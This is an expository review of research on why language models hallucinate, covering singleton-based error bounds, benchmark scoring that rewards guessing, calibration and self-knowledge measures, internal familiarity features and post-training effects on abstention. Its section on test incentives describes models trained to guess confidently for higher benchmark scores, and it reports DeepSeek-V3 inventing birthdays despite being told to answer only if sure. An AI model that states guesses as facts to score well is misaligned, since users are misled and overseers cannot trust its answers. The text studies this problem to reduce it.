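Suppose users ask a model for the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often. It always gives the right date for 800 of them, and for the other 200 it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates per person, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date for those 200 people has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model rejects all of them, including the right ones. It misclassifies 200 of the 1,000 valid statements and none of the false ones, which is 10% of the test. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, since one guess in 365 is right.

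The reduction also predicts which errors are likely. A model will rarely misspell a word, because spelling follows patterns that let it learn to tell correct spellings from misspellings. No such pattern links a person to their birthday, so the model can recognize the right date only if the corpus contains it.

Other errors arise because the model is a poor fit for the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its thinking text, correctly counted one. A better model can remove this kind of error, though it still could not work out a stranger's birthday.

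For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derived a new version of the singleton bound:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is now the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million examples and no miscalibration, the error rate is at least 18%. A calibrated model can provably get as low as about 20.1% under these conditions, which is about 2 percentage points above that lower bound. The 2023 formula is almost useless for birthdays, because its third term alone subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points.

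### What more parameters and more data can change

The number of parameters does not appear in the singleton bound:

| Term | Depends on | Effect of more parameters | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | Corpus | None | Lower if the new text repeats old facts, possibly higher if it adds many rare ones |
| 2/E | Type of question | None | None |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Size of the corpus | None | Shrinks |
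| δ | Model and training method | No fixed direction | No fixed direction |

Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose the statements a model accepts make up 80% of real text, but the model gives them only 70% of its probability. Raising their probability would improve its predictions, so training tends to close the gap. A larger base model therefore can't get below the minimum error rate by predicting text better. If anything, the minimum applies more strictly as prediction improves.

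Real models can make many more errors than this minimum, however. The program that memorizes its whole corpus needs only one exposure to each fact and has unlimited storage, whereas real models usually need many exposures and, by the counting argument, can hold only a limited number of facts. Increasing a model's size can therefore reduce the errors above the minimum, which concern facts in the corpus that the model has not learned or cannot recall.

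Kalai and Vempala use scholarly references to illustrate the difference. Most published papers appear many times on the web, in other papers' reference lists, on authors' pages and in indexes. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training data, so the theory does not imply that a model must invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of invented references. This fits the later finding by Smith and colleagues that larger models give more accurate references.

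The effect of more data is harder to predict. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections a constant fraction of the items appear exactly once, however large the collection grows. But the bound uses the singleton rate, which counts facts that appear once as a share of all statements, not of distinct facts. If the ten birthday statements grew to a hundred statements about 20 people, 12 of whom appeared once, the share of people who appear once would still be 60%, but the singleton rate would have fallen from 30% to 12%.

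Adding more text from the same source can only lower the expected missing mass. It can rise when developers add a different kind of text, such as the minutes of local meetings, which may record many facts that appear nowhere else. Removing duplicates from a corpus can also turn repeated facts into singletons.

The missing mass also depends on what users ask. The theorem assumes that questions come up as often in use as in the training text. If users ask about obscure people more often than the corpus mentions them, the error rate can be higher than an estimate based on the singleton rate.

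### Varying the singleton rate in experiments

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation between singletons, or "monofacts", and false statements. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were lists of an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. A bigram model can combine parts of different lists, for example by giving *Dune: Part Two* the wrong director.

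Miao and Kearns sampled 10,000 lists for each model and controlled how often each list was repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose in a nearly straight line from about 0 to 50%. A slope below one is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

They then fine-tuned four language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, the models produced fewer false statements when the rate was lower.

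A second experiment kept the singleton rate fixed and deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating a small, randomly chosen part of the training examples. With T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut false statements by about 40%. This supports the theory's prediction that a model can make fewer errors if it is less calibrated.

The effect depended heavily on the model and the timing:

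| Models | Repetition at the end of training | Repetition at the start |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Fewer false statements | Little or no effect |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | More false statements | 8 to 10% fewer |

Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect in any of the four. Miao and Kearns suggest that differences in architecture explain the pattern, but they did not test this.

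The 40% reduction is also less useful than it sounds for someone who asks a question. Miao and Kearns measured false statements while the models generated biographies freely. A model can improve on that measure by producing the repeated biographies more often, without learning anything about the others. They separately tested how well the models completed sentences such as "[Name]'s birthday is". With repetition, the error rate on this task dipped slightly and then stayed about level, while in normal training it kept falling. So repetition reduced false statements when the model chose what to say, but did not make it better at closed-book questions.

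The experiments confirm the direction of the effect more than its size. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relation between singletons, miscalibration and errors varied with the model and the data. They fine-tuned models on structured facts rather than pretraining a large model on web text. The paper's listed reviewers were Kalai and Vempala themselves.

### Objections to the bound

A language model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the reading that such statements are unavoidable, although their title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, suggests it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated, because real text contains many statements that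 it would never produce.

In the birthday example, the model can avoid errors without violating the bound by abstaining. Suppose it now says "I don't know" for all 200 people whose birthdays it lacks, although the training text always gives a date. It still fails to recognize the 200 right dates, so the first term of the formula remains 20%. But δ is now also 20%, because the known birthdays and the abstentions make up all of the model's output but only 80% of the training text. The two terms cancel, and the formula no longer requires any errors.

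The 2025 theorem allows for abstention during pretraining. If people in the training text often said "I don't know", a calibrated model would say it equally often. But people who don't know a birthday mostly write nothing about it, so the training text rarely contains admissions of ignorance where a base model would need them to imitate.

A calibrated model's uncertainty shows in its probabilities, but not necessarily in its answers. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday may correctly give each of 365 dates the same probability, but any answer it generates will still be a single date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A reader would need to see more than one of these answers to tell that the model was guessing.

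If calibration leads to errors, a developer might try to avoid them by giving it up. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that this is not enough if the model keeps making statements it has not seen. They call the probability of such statements the innovation rate. If a model spreads this probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of them are false. If it concentrates the probability on one, that one is almost certainly false too. With 99% confidence,

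share of false statements ≥ innovation rate × (1 − 100 × K/U)

K is the largest possible number of true statements, and U is the number of unseen statements, true or false. If the innovation rate, the share of a model's output that it did not see in training, is 10% and K/U is one in a million, at least 9.999% of the output is false. Always choosing the most probable birthday for a stranger therefore does not help. To avoid these errors, the model has to repeat what it has seen or assert nothing.

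Corpus size does not appear in this formula, so Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate errors once a model makes unseen statements. But more data could lower the innovation rate if it supplied facts the model would otherwise invent. They still assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

That assumption is the weakest part of the theory. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that it would make discovery practically impossible, since any new statement would almost certainly be false. In science, existing results make some new statements much more plausible than others. If a plausible statement is true with probability γ, a model that proposes such statements will produce γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each falsehood. That is one discovery for each falsehood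 at γ = 0.5, and one for every nine falsehoods at γ = 0.1.

In one experiment, models from two open families were trained to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that produce a given pattern of gene regulation. The correct answers became known only after the cutoff of the models' original training data. Models trained on data with more singletons (items that appear only once) found more of these answers. The relation weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. The tendency to go beyond the training data, which leads models to state wrong birthdays, can therefore also help them make discoveries.

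The singleton rate also overstates the minimum error rate for factual questions with guessable answers, such as a person's country, because some guesses about unseen people will be right. The bound is most accurate for facts like birthdays, where a guess is almost always wrong.

### Why guessing pays on tests

The singleton bound applies to base models, so post-training could still teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has not fully succeeded because developers want high benchmark scores and most benchmarks reward guessing.

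Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess that is right with probability p earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers on a scale, and by their reading it may still rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains hallucinations.

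A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, the average score from answering is

p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only if p > k/(1 + k). To make a test-taker answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, set k/(1 + k) = t and solve for k:

k = t/(1 − t)

For a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with 80% confidence then earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving. One with 70% confidence earns 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points, so it is better to abstain. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for this threshold as 2, but by their formula a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) If the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, the penalty is 1, and answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being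 right is above 50%.

The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, and the other guesses and gets four of them right:

| | Abstains when it does not know | Always answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong | 0 | 36 |
| Score without a penalty | 60 | 64 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 60 | −44 |

On a leaderboard without penalties, the model that makes 36 false statements ranks first.

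The incentive to guess is strongest on questions where guesses often succeed. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns none, guessing 100 unknown birthdays adds only about 0.27 points on average, while guessing 100 yes-or-no answers adds 50. Even the small gain on birthdays favors guessing over abstaining. Reinforcement learning with this scoring would occasionally reward a correctly guessed birthday but never an "I don't know".

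### Whether rescored benchmarks would be enough

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. They want the developers of established benchmarks to do this, including benchmarks for other skills, such as the programming test SWE-bench. Separate hallucination tests with penalties already exist, but they think these cannot outweigh the many prominent tests that reward guessing.

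Stating the threshold lets a single model adjust its behavior to the risk. When the penalty is hidden, no imperfect model is best for every use, because a cautious model does best under some penalties and a bold one under others. Testers can check for this ability, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration, by varying the stated threshold and seeing whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

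The evidence that rescoring would reduce hallucinations is mostly indirect. The mathematics shows what an ideal test-taker would do, and the survey of benchmarks shows that most reward guessing. Neither shows how much of the guessing in released models comes from this incentive. That depends on how developers reward models during post-training, which they often don't disclose. Developers could also encourage abstention without waiting for public leaderboards to change, as Google's Gemma team did by including examples of hedging and refusal in its training data.

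An instruction may also fail to change what a model does, as the three false birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 show. Developers would probably have to train models under the new scoring, not just test them with it. A single penalty or a complete refusal also suits long answers poorly, since a biography can contain twenty true statements and one false one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question.

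OpenAI says in *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. Models will therefore still need to abstain on some questions, however much they learn.

But a scoring rule can only make a model use the information it has about its own uncertainty. If the rule favors answering only above 75% confidence, a model that is 60% confident in every answer scores best by declining every question, which removes its right answers along with its errors. Penalizing errors does not in itself enable a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, although training with a penalty might help it learn to.

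## Whether larger models are better at telling what they know from what they do not

In early experiments with models of up to 52 billion parameters, larger models were better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Later studies mostly agree that larger models have better-calibrated confidence, but this can happen simply because they are right more often. The evidence is mixed on whether they are also better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The errors that remain in a larger model may be harder to recognize, which can hide an improvement in this ability.

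### Asking a model about its own answer

The view that larger models are better at telling what they know from what they do not goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four were trained on 850 billion tokens, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of size.

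One of their measures is P(True). They first have the model generate an answer to a question, for instance that James Monroe was the third US president. They then give the model the question and the proposed answer in a new prompt and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to (A).

Without examples, the models gave poorly calibrated judgments, often close to 50%. Putting twenty solved examples in the prompt mostly fixed the calibration but did less to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones. On questions with short answers, the models also judged better when the prompt listed five of their own answers to the same question.

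In almost all tests, larger models were better at judging their own answers. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right more often than the model's answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that the ability to check answers improves faster than the ability to produce them.

However, P(True) can improve simply because a model knows more. Kadavath and colleagues sampled each answer from the model's probabilities. If a model asked who the third US president was gives Jefferson 80% and Monroe 10%, it will sometimes answer "Monroe", and it can reject this answer because it knows the right one. A larger model knows more answers, so more of its errors are probably slips of this kind. Catching them is useful, but it is a different ability from recognizing when the model doesn't know the answer at all.

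### Predicting success before answering

The other measure, P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", comes from the question alone. To obtain it, Kadavath and colleagues trained the model further:

1. The model generated 30 answers to each of many TriviaQA questions, and an automatic check counted how many were right.
2. They added an extra output to the network and trained it to predict the share of right answers from the question. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the question appeared 20 times in the training data with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".
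3. On a new question, they read the prediction from this output before the model answered.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated in the larger models, and the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864. The predictor worked much less well on most other kinds of task, as these AUROC values for the same model show:

| Test | Predictor trained on trivia only | Predictor trained on the first four tasks |
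|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Short Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On unfamiliar tasks, larger models were generally better at separating questions they could answer from those they could not, but calibration was often poor even in the largest model. On the story passages, the predictor trained on trivia gave low probabilities to nearly everything, whether or not the model could supply the missing word.

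P(IK) did respond sensibly to new information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%, although the training had included no such articles.

A predictor like this may learn which questions are hard in general, not which ones this particular model can answer. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. Model A answered 650 test questions that B got wrong, and B answered 826 that A got wrong. On average, A's P(IK) was 0.463 for the questions only A could answer and 0.408 for those only B could answer. B's averaged 0.477 for the questions only B could answer and 0.409 for those only A could answer. So P(IK) partly reflects what the individual model knows,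 but the difference is only about six percentage points.

They also trained each model to predict the other's success. For B's results, a predictor built from B had an AUROC of 0.872, and one built from A had 0.846. For A's results, both predictors had an AUROC of 0.863. A different model of the same size can therefore learn most of what looks like self-knowledge on trivia questions, presumably because it has also learned that obscure subjects are hard.

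### Better calibration without better self-knowledge

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration on multiple-choice questions also improved with size. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because calibration error depends on how often the model is right. Suppose two models both state 90% confidence in every answer:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in every answer | 0.90 | 0.90 |
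| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The large model's calibration error is one eighth of the small model's, but neither model's confidence helps predict which of its answers are wrong.

Real models can come close to this. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions and state a confidence from 0 to 100. The median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 for every model on both question sets. Calibration improved with size because accuracy rose toward this fixed level. The results for two of the three families on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, were:

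| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |

The largest Gemma model's calibration error is a tenth of the smallest one's, but its confidence is still almost useless for finding errors. The confidence of larger Qwen models is somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones, including on the other question set, TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Their AUROC on that set rose from 0.477 to 0.629.

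Part of that improvement may also come from larger models knowing more, rather than from better self-knowledge. The smallest models did about as well as random guessing, so most of their right answers were probably lucky guesses, which no confidence signal can separate from unlucky ones. As a model learns more, its AUROC can rise above 0.5 just because it now has some knowledge to recognize.

Shen also looked for confidence thresholds above which a model's error rate would stay below 20%, with a statistical guarantee. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set had such a threshold. In two of them, the model was already so accurate that the threshold withheld less than 7% of its answers. The third was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen on TruthfulQA, which answered 44% of the questions and got 14% of those wrong, compared with 21.5% when it answered everything.

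### Discrimination in newer models

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compared five models on general, academic and medical questions. They tried nine ways of measuring confidence, including P(True) and the probability of the answer's text. These are averages over the three question sets, using each model's best method on each set except in the last column:

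| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | AUROC, best method | AUROC, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 3 billion | 33% | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4 billion (effective) | 38% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 billion | 49% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 58% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | not published | 61% | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Accuracy nearly doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, while the best AUROC stays at about 0.7. On each of the three question sets, a model other than the most accurate one was best at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that a model does not need to be very capable to assess its own answers.

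The comparison does not isolate size, because every model comes from a different family. Choosing the best of nine methods after seeing the results also inflates every model's score and may hide differences between them. With P(True) alone, GPT-OSS did no better than chance. Its best results came from the probability of the answer's text, which involves no self-evaluation. GPT-OSS also graded every answer in the study, including its own, and grading errors would make confidence look less informative than it is. The table is good evidence that a small model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as a much more accurate model can, but it can't show what would happen if one developer trained the same model at several sizes.

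Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success before each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. They switched thinking off so that a model could not solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where AUROC, the measure of this ability, appeared to rise with capability. Even so, most Claude models scored below several Llama and GPT models.

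A second experiment shows why a model's decisions are an unreliable guide to this ability. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming tasks, chosen so the model could solve about half of them. The model earned one dollar for each success, lost one dollar for each failure, and could decline a task. Claude Sonnet 3.5 declined more often after seeing its failures, and its profits rose. But its AUROC did not improve, which means it had become more cautious without getting better at telling which tasks it could solve.

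In a third experiment, on longer programming tasks, models that used thinking predicted their success no better than models that did not. Programming requires a different skill from recalling facts, and a model might predict its success at one better than at the other.

According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), studies generally find that larger models are better at judging their own performance. The survey notes exceptions among models trained to reason, where the smallest model in a family is sometimes best at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

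Some of the studies in that survey use a measure from psychology that adjusts for how well the model does the task itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another overview, describes it as the ratio

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

d′ measures how well the answers separate right options from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the observed link between confidence and correctness if confidence used all the information behind the answers. If the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1, confidence loses none of that information. The ratio adjusts for how much a model knows, which matters for Shen's smallest models because their low AUROC may only reflect how little they know.

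The adjusted measure still depends on how researchers ask for confidence. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), all seven models had a higher M-ratio when they rated their confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, although their accuracy stayed about the same. Two studies that use different confidence scales may therefore get different results for the same models.

Small tests also give mixed results. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROC scores for how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors. GPT-5 scored higher than the smaller GPT-5 nano (0.919 against 0.644), but GPT-4.1 mini scored lower than the smaller GPT-4.1 nano (0.786 against 0.873). Each figure comes from only 108 questions. The newer GPT-5.5 answered all of them correctly, so there were no errors to compare with its correct answers.

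Training may matter more than size. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), training aimed at self-knowledge raised the AUROC to about 0.75 in models of every size tested. A simulation by Yona and colleagues suggests that, at that level, a cautious model would still have to withhold many of its right answers.

### Models whose training facts are all known

In most studies, researchers don't know whether the fact a model got wrong was in its training data. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron, Culp and colleagues removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch on entries from a Google database. Each entry consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and the name of a song. Each fact appeared once per pass through the data.

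Hron and colleagues trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They used either about 6.5 million facts for up to 200 passes or about 65 million facts for up to 20. They then gave each model a subject and a relation and had it produce the object. An answer counted as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects listed for that pair. The models never abstained, so the figures below are shares of wrong answers among all answers.

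For a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer training led to fewer errors. A model of the same size, trained for the same number of passes on ten times as many facts, made more errors. With ordinary web text, by contrast, more data usually helps, partly because the added text repeats facts and patterns already in the training data.

After its longest training on the smaller set, the largest model still gave wrong answers about 5% of the time on facts it had trained on. Getting the error rate this low took at least 20 passes over the training data and a model about ten times as large as the usual rule for balancing model size and training text recommends. Always choosing the most probable token cut the error rate to about 1.5%, but the model then listed fewer of the valid answers when a question had several, such as the tracks on an album.

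Every model was wrong at least half the time on facts held out of training. Long training made this worse, so there was a trade-off between remembering the training facts and guessing sensibly about others.

The largest model probably had enough space to store all 6.5 million facts. At the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, its 1.6 billion parameters could hold about 490 bits per fact, far more than a song title or a birth date requires. Its errors more likely arose because it had not been trained on each fact often enough, or because it assigned most of the probability to the right answer but sometimes produced another.

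Hron and colleagues then trained separate detectors for each language model to recognize its remaining false answers. The best detectors were copies of the model with all parameters fine-tuned for this one purpose. They did not have to keep any other skill, so their performance is roughly an upper limit on what the model could achieve by criticizing its own answers.

Hron and colleagues found that larger detectors were better at judging a given model's answers, but that larger models' answers were harder to judge. They plotted precision (the share of flagged answers that are false) against recall (the share of false answers that the detector flags) for every possible threshold and computed the area under the curve. This area was smaller for larger language models.

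### Harder errors or a weaker signal

Part of this decline is purely arithmetical. Hron and colleagues state that the area does not depend on how common errors are, but it does. Suppose a detector flags 80% of false answers and 10% of right ones, whichever model it judges:

| Per 1,000 answers | Model that is wrong 50% of the time | Model that is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| False answers flagged | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
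| Right answers flagged by mistake | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Precision | 400/450 = 89% | 40/135 = 30% |

The detector separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both columns, but precision falls by two thirds because right answers far outnumber wrong ones in the second. A detector that flags answers at random has an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the error rate, so even this baseline falls as models improve. AUROC does not depend on the error rate, but Hron and colleagues do not report it. Their result therefore shows that finding a large model's errors involves more false alarms, but does not establish that the signal itself gets weaker.

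AUROC can fall for another reason, which statisticians call a selection effect. A larger model answers many of the questions that a smaller one got wrong, and these may be the ones where the smaller model's confidence was rightly low. The errors left over are then the deceptive ones. In this invented example, each cell gives the result and the model's confidence:

| Questions | Small model | Large model |
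|---|---|---|
| 50 about common facts | Right, 0.8 | Right, 0.8 |
| 40 about rarer facts | Wrong, 0.2 | Right, 0.8 |
| 10 with a tempting false answer | Wrong, 0.8 | Wrong, 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The large model's confidence is as appropriate as the small model's on 60 of the questions, and it has correctly risen on the other 40. Yet AUROC falls from 0.9 for the small model to 0.5 for the large one. The large model is still the better one to use. If both decline to answer whenever their confidence is below 0.5, the large model gives 90 right answers and the small model gives 50, and each gives 10 wrong answers.

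Kadavath and colleagues separated the two influences by having models of each size judge answers generated by models of every size. Larger models were better judges of any given set of answers, but answers from smaller models were always easier to judge. Up to 52 billion parameters, the improvement in judging outweighed the added difficulty of the answers, so larger models were better at judging their own. In the studies by Kapikiran and colleagues and by Barkan and colleagues, the two influences may roughly cancel out, although neither study was designed to test this.

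A large model can judge a small model's answer well because it knows the fact, so the experiment does not show that larger models are better at telling what they themselves know. To test that, researchers would have to ask models of different sizes the same questions and check whether the larger models are less confident than the smaller ones on questions that neither can answer. None of the studies above reports this comparison for factual questions.

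If the remaining errors are those made with high confidence, users will find them hard to spot, whether or not a selection effect is the cause.

### Features that respond to familiar names

Models carry an internal signal about whether they know something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large set of patterns, using only a few at a time. Many of these patterns, called features, correspond to something recognizable.

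Researchers asked two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four categories, some of the models' internal features were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones. One feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and the invented film *20 Angry Men*, while one for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*. A Llama model had similar features.

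These features influence whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the post-trained version of the smaller Gemma 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined nearly all of them, and they could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature, the model refused much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model.

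Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which nobody had trained to decline questions. So pretraining had already produced a familiarity signal, which post-training seems to have connected to refusals.

A model's statements about its knowledge may reflect this signal only weakly. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones, and strengthening the features shifted its replies only slightly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) studied more generally whether models can report their internal states. He inserted the pattern for a concept into the activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, more often than the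 other models. The results suggest that this ability improves somewhat with capability, but they also depended on post-training, and the experiment did not involve factual knowledge.

A model may recognize a name without knowing the fact in question. Researchers who traced the same kind of mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku found that "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and that features for known names suppress them. The model declined to say which sport the unknown Michael Batkin plays. But when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name activated some of the features for known names, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model declined to answer, but this took unusually strong interventions, so the explanation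 is probably incomplete.

A signal tied to the whole question would avoid this mistake. Ferrando and colleagues found such a feature at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, about the same as the best methods in Kapikiran and colleagues' study.

Larger models might be more prone to errors caused by familiar names, because they recognize more people and places but still lack particular details about many of them, such as the founding years in Li's test. Nobody appears to have measured whether model size affects how often a familiar name leads a model to answer when it would otherwise refuse.

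## Whether released models decline to answer when they do not know

Some released models now decline most of the questions they cannot answer correctly, while others still give false answers to nearly all of them. Much of this difference probably comes from post-training, which influences how confident a model has to be before it answers. The number of parameters does not explain the difference. A low hallucination rate can come from judging well when to answer or from refusing often, and recent scores include examples of both.

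### The threshold for answering

A model can contain a useful signal about what it knows, such as the features Ferrando and colleagues found in a base model, without acting on it. To act on such a signal, a model needs a confidence threshold below which it declines to answer. Post-training sets this threshold through example answers and rewards, often without anyone choosing a number.

The threshold alone can change the hallucination rate enormously. Suppose a well-calibrated model has a confidence of 0.9 in its answers to 40 questions, 0.5 in its answers to 20, and 0.1 in its answers to another 40:

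| Rule | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Decline below 0.3 | 46 | 14 | 40 | 26% |
| Decline below 0.7 | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% |

The model's factual knowledge is the same in every row, and its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well. Going from the first rule to the last removes 46 wrong answers and 14 right ones.

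Instructions can move the threshold too. When Epoch AI began telling models that a wrong guess carries no penalty, they almost stopped declining questions.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave early evidence that post-training can distort a model's confidence. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model had an expected calibration error of 0.007, meaning that the probability it assigned to an answer almost exactly matched how often such answers were right. After post-training, the error was 0.074. This comparison measures only calibration, so it does not show whether GPT-4 also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

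Post-training examples can also teach a model to guess. Training a model on the answer to a question about a fact it has never stored trains it to state something it does not know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by fine-tuning a version of Google's PaLM 2 on factual questions and varying the share about facts it did not know. The model learned these facts more slowly than the rest, and as it learned them, it made more errors on facts it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided most of this increase in errors. Replacing the answers the model did not know with "I don't know" also helped.

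In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes, with and without post-training, from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks ranged from addition and anagrams to geography, and only some tested factual recall. The larger and more heavily post-trained models gave more right answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions and often answered wrongly instead. Evasive replies counted as avoidance even if the model did not admit ignorance, so part of the decline may only mean that the newer models stayed on topic.

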